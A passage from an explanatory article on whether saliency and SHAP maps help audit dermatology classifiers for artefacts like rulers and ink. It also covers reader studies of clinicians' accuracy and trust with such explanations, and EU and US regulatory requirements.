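A developer can combine these methods, starting with maps because they need the least preparation. The maps should cover several hundred photographs, since three random photographs from ISIC 2019 would include an ink mark only about 7% of the time. DeGrave notes that teams building COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays published only one to three maps each.

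A developer can use the masks that Wegley and colleagues drew for ISIC 2019 to add up the attributions inside each ink mark or dark corner and compare the total with that for an equally large area of plain skin. Rulers take more work because the masks combine them with hair. The background set should be free of these artefacts, since an artefact that also appears in the reference images gets little credit. Whatever the maps look like, the classifier may also be relying on lighting, colour or sharpness.

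The next step is to edit the photographs, both by erasing rulers and by adding them to photographs of moles that have none. Erasing alone can miss the problem, because a network that gives a high score to either a ruler or a suspicious lesion will still score a suspicious lesion highly without the ruler. Any pasted object may disturb the network, so a useful control is to add a different object of the same size and contrast. The 2019 experiment avoided this problem by using real ink on real skin. To test for reliance on a colour cast, the developer can shift the colour of the whole photograph by about as much as real cameras differ.

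Editing one photograph can show that an artefact affects the classifier, but not how often it changes a diagnosis. To measure that, the developer repeats the edit on many photographs of moles and melanomas and counts the changed diagnoses separately for each group. If none of 100 moles changes diagnosis, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The effect in practice also depends on how common the artefact is. If a ruler turns 40% of moles into false alarms and 14% of mole photographs contain one, rulers add at most 5.6 percentage points to the false-alarm rate.

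Comparing the network's scores on existing photographs with and without rulers is less reliable than editing rulers in or out of the same photographs. Doctors may measure the lesions that worry them, so the two groups can differ in more than the ruler. Rane and colleagues showed how misleading such a correlation can be. They audited a network trained without images showing the microscope lens, using test photographs in which the lens often appeared with melanoma. A linear probe, which checks whether a layer of the network contains information about the lens, assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance. Their own method, which accounts for the diagnosis and the other artefacts, assigned it less than 1%.

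If the edits confirm the problem, cropping the images may be enough, as it was for ink. Retraining can also help. In the study of coloured patches, retraining with ten cleaned images reduced the networks' reliance on the patches. The edits then have to be repeated on the corrected network for every suspected artefact, because a network that no longer uses the ruler may still use the ink.

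## Do such maps help clinicians judge a prediction?

A dermatologist with a patient in the room has only the prediction and perhaps a map, and can't edit photographs and rerun the network as a developer can. The map might improve the diagnosis, make the doctor more confident, or help the doctor notice a wrong prediction. Reader studies, in which people diagnose photographs with different kinds of help, have found clear gains in confidence and trust, a small and uncertain gain in accuracy, and no reliable gain in noticing errors. The skin studies described here used Grad-CAM maps, not signed SHAP maps.

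### What the prediction does on its own

Predictions change diagnoses even without an explanation. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, asked 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to sort lesions into seven diagnoses. Seeing the classifier's probability for each diagnosis raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing only the probability of malignancy did not help, nor did seeing similar images with known diagnoses, which readers increasingly ignored. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports that probabilities from the PanDerm model raised the accuracy of 41 readers from 69% to 80%.

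Wrong predictions can make clinicians less accurate. Tschandl and Rinner's team altered the AI's probabilities so that a wrong diagnosis ranked highest. For the 155 readers in this test, a median gain of 9.5 percentage points became a loss of 6.3, and even the experts were vulnerable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (Maron and colleagues, 2020), 12 dermatologists saw the AI's answer after making their own diagnosis. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong diagnosis in 39% of cases on average. Neither experiment included explanations, but a useful explanation would have to prevent errors like these.

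### Do explanations make diagnoses more accurate?

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a classifier that detects named features, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge, and classifies a lesion as melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. The explanation listed the detected features in words, labelled the evidence for each as strong or weak, and outlined the areas with Grad-CAM values in the top fifth.

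The 116 clinicians who finished the study, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatology residents, diagnosed the same lesions three times, at least two weeks apart. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the prediction alone and 73.2% with the explanation added. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant (P = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better than with the prediction alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

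A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain. It used a better classifier, showed only the classifier's most confident explanation and tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation added (P = 0.013). Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 lesions, so the gain amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per person. A similar gain among the 25 who wore a dedicated eye tracker was not statistically significant.

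In both studies, everyone saw the plain prediction first and the explanation later, for the same lesions. Some of the gain could come from seeing a lesion again or from working more carefully the second time. The researchers cite evidence from radiology that doctors remember medical images poorly, which makes the first possibility less likely but does not address the second. A better design would give half the dermatologists the explanation first. The explanations also combined text with outlines, so neither study shows what the outlines alone contributed.

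The evidence on who benefits from explanations is inconsistent. In the 2024 study, the clinicians with the most dermoscopy experience gained slightly more, while in the 2025 study the gain was unrelated to years of experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained most and experts did not benefit significantly.

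### Confidence and trust

In the 2024 study, adding the explanation to the prediction barely changed the clinicians' accuracy, but it raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the classifier by 18%.

Clinicians should trust a prediction more when it is more reliable, but their trust did not follow the classifier's own certainty. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the explained predictions an average trust score of 6.95 when the classifier was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain, even though the display showed how strong the evidence was. Their trust rose slightly when the classifier named the same melanoma features as they had, but a classifier can name a feature that the doctor also sees and still get the diagnosis wrong.

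Clinicians' stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes clinicians who express scepticism about AI advice but follow it anyway. Studies therefore need to record what clinicians do with wrong predictions as well as how they rate them.

### Do explanations help people notice errors?

Higher accuracy does not mean that readers have become better at noticing errors. Suppose there are only two diagnoses, and the classifier is right on a share $p$ of the lesions. If a reader accepts a share $a$ of its correct predictions and a share $w$ of its wrong ones, the reader's accuracy is

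$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-w)$$

If a classifier is right 81% of the time, a reader who accepts its predictions ten percentage points more often, whether they are right or wrong, becomes about six percentage points more accurate without getting any better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

The 2024 study is consistent with something like this. With explanations, clinicians' agreement with wrong predictions rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but the rise was not statistically significant (confidence interval −1.2 to +10.9 points). The other published figures imply that agreement with correct predictions rose from about 80% to 82%, if the classifier was right on 81% of the lesions shown. Each clinician saw only about three wrong predictions, too few to determine whether explanations make errors harder to notice, but the results give no sign that explanations make them easier to notice.

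Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested a heat map without accompanying text. They randomly assigned 623 people without medical training to one of four kinds of help in telling melanomas from nevi in ordinary photographs. Each person judged 12 lesions, and the AI was right on 10 of them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the same people's answers without help.

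| Help given | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Plus a Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Plus similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Plus an explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Adding the Grad-CAM map made little difference compared with showing the prediction alone. The written explanation made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. If the effects in the first two columns stayed the same but the AI were right on only 60% of the lesions, people would do slightly worse with any of the four kinds of help than with none.

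Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, but on a wide range of skin diseases rather than melanoma. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction without an explanation helped most, although its lead over the written explanation was not statistically significant. Only the Grad-CAM map and the written explanation significantly raised the physicians' confidence, so here too gains in confidence did not match gains in accuracy. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

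Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. But the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so they had little accuracy to lose, and the result may partly reflect the difficulty of the task. To support their explanation, the researchers report that 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task. This suggests that training protects people, but it does not show that explanations do.

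Outside dermatology, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points even when it came with explanations, which did not help them recognize the bias. This drop includes the effect of the wrong predictions themselves, so it does not measure harm done by the explanations.

A map can also lead readers to reject a correct prediction. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a tumour that the AI correctly called malignant. Seven of eight readers thought the heat map marked the wrong region, and seven kept their benign diagnosis. For another lesion, which the AI correctly called benign, all eight found the marked region relevant, yet five still called the lesion malignant. The researchers picked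 these cases because they were controversial, so they can't be used to estimate how often readers reject correct predictions.

### Would a signed SHAP map do better?

Unlike a Grad-CAM map, a SHAP map could show a doctor evidence against the predicted diagnosis. A large blue area on the melanoma map might prompt a second look, but whether it does is still unknown, and several findings suggest practical obstacles.

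The dermatologists who advised Chanda and Hauser's team rejected heat maps because the colours hid the lesion, forcing them to switch between two images. The study used outlines instead. SHAP's image plot would have the same problem, since it replaces the colour photograph with a faint grey copy. Outlining only the highest SHAP values would keep the lesion visible but discard the evidence against the diagnosis, and showing that evidence is the main reason to use a signed map.

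Colour scales can also be a problem. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged five maps of muscle scans. Most found the maps of little diagnostic use, and some questioned the colour scale or disagreed with the marked areas. A reader who takes blue to mean "unimportant" would misread a SHAP map more seriously than a Grad-CAM map.

Region attributions might be easier to read than thousands of coloured pixels. The closest test is *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), in which clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from faces. One group saw heat maps with a relevance score for each facial region. The clinicians found the AI support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had limited effect on their overall performance.

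A proper test for dermoscopy would show dermatologists the same predictions with and without signed region attributions, in random order, and include enough wrong predictions to measure how often dermatologists accept a wrong one. It would also need a group that sees a map made without the network, such as a fixed outline around the lesion. If that map raised confidence as much as the attributions did, the gain in confidence would not depend on information about the classifier.

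### Validation or explanation?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the study by Xu and colleagues, argued against relying on such explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), written with Oakden-Rayner and Beam. Doctors who see a highlighted region tend to find a feature there that they consider important and take it as the reason for the prediction. The prediction then seems well founded, whether or not the network used that feature. They conclude that explanations of single predictions give false reassurance, and that thorough testing, on both data like the training data and data from elsewhere, is a more direct way to establish that a system is reliable.

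In the reader studies, explanations raised trust more clearly than accuracy, which supports the concern that they can reassure doctors without improving their judgment. Testing can also reveal failures that a map of a single lesion cannot show. For example, the networks of Pınar and colleagues lost 25 points of balanced accuracy on photographs from Barcelona. Such a drop also affects how much AI help benefits doctors, because that depends on how often the AI is right on the patients at hand.

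Chanda and Hauser's team agree that validation is essential but argue that doctors also need explanations they can check, so that their trust is justified. Their explanations therefore name the feature as well as its location. A dermatologist can check whether a lesion has black dots at its edge and object if it doesn't. This gives a better basis for discussion than a coloured patch, although it still doesn't show whether the prediction is right.

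A network can score well on tests while relying on artefacts, so maps remain useful to developers for auditing it. Ghassemi's argument concerns the use of maps at the bedside, where nobody can check a suspicion by editing photographs.

Maps can also help people learn. Tschandl and colleagues examined their classifier's Grad-CAM maps and found that the classifier gave more weight to the skin around the lesion for actinic keratoses than for other diagnoses. This makes medical sense, because sun damage causes these lesions and also affects the surrounding skin. They then taught medical students to look for sun damage there, and the share of pigmented actinic keratoses that the students recognized rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. The researchers compared maps across many lesions and tested the idea on people, so nobody had to trust the map of an individual patient.

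When doctors use AI as a second opinion, the timing of its answer may matter as much as the form of its explanation. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. Physicians and lay people both tended to defer more when the AI came first, though the difference was not statistically significant for lay people. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), an MIT News article, the researchers suggest that the AI could point out other conditions to consider after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

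### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act sets the transparency duty for high-risk systems and requires instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 adds that the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. These duties apply to AI in medical devices no earlier than August 2027. The Act does not prescribe a heat map, and one that raises trust without helping doctors notice errors would do little to meet Article 14. The specific rules on automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, concern decisions made solely by a machine, so they would normally not cover a diagnosis where a dermatologist has the final say. Chanda and Hauser's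 team go beyond the law's text when they write that it requires all algorithm-based decisions to be interpretable.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a SHAP map would not exempt a melanoma classifier from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published non-binding transparency principles that call for clear information about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. A SHAP map could contribute information about the logic, but it cannot replace the performance figures.
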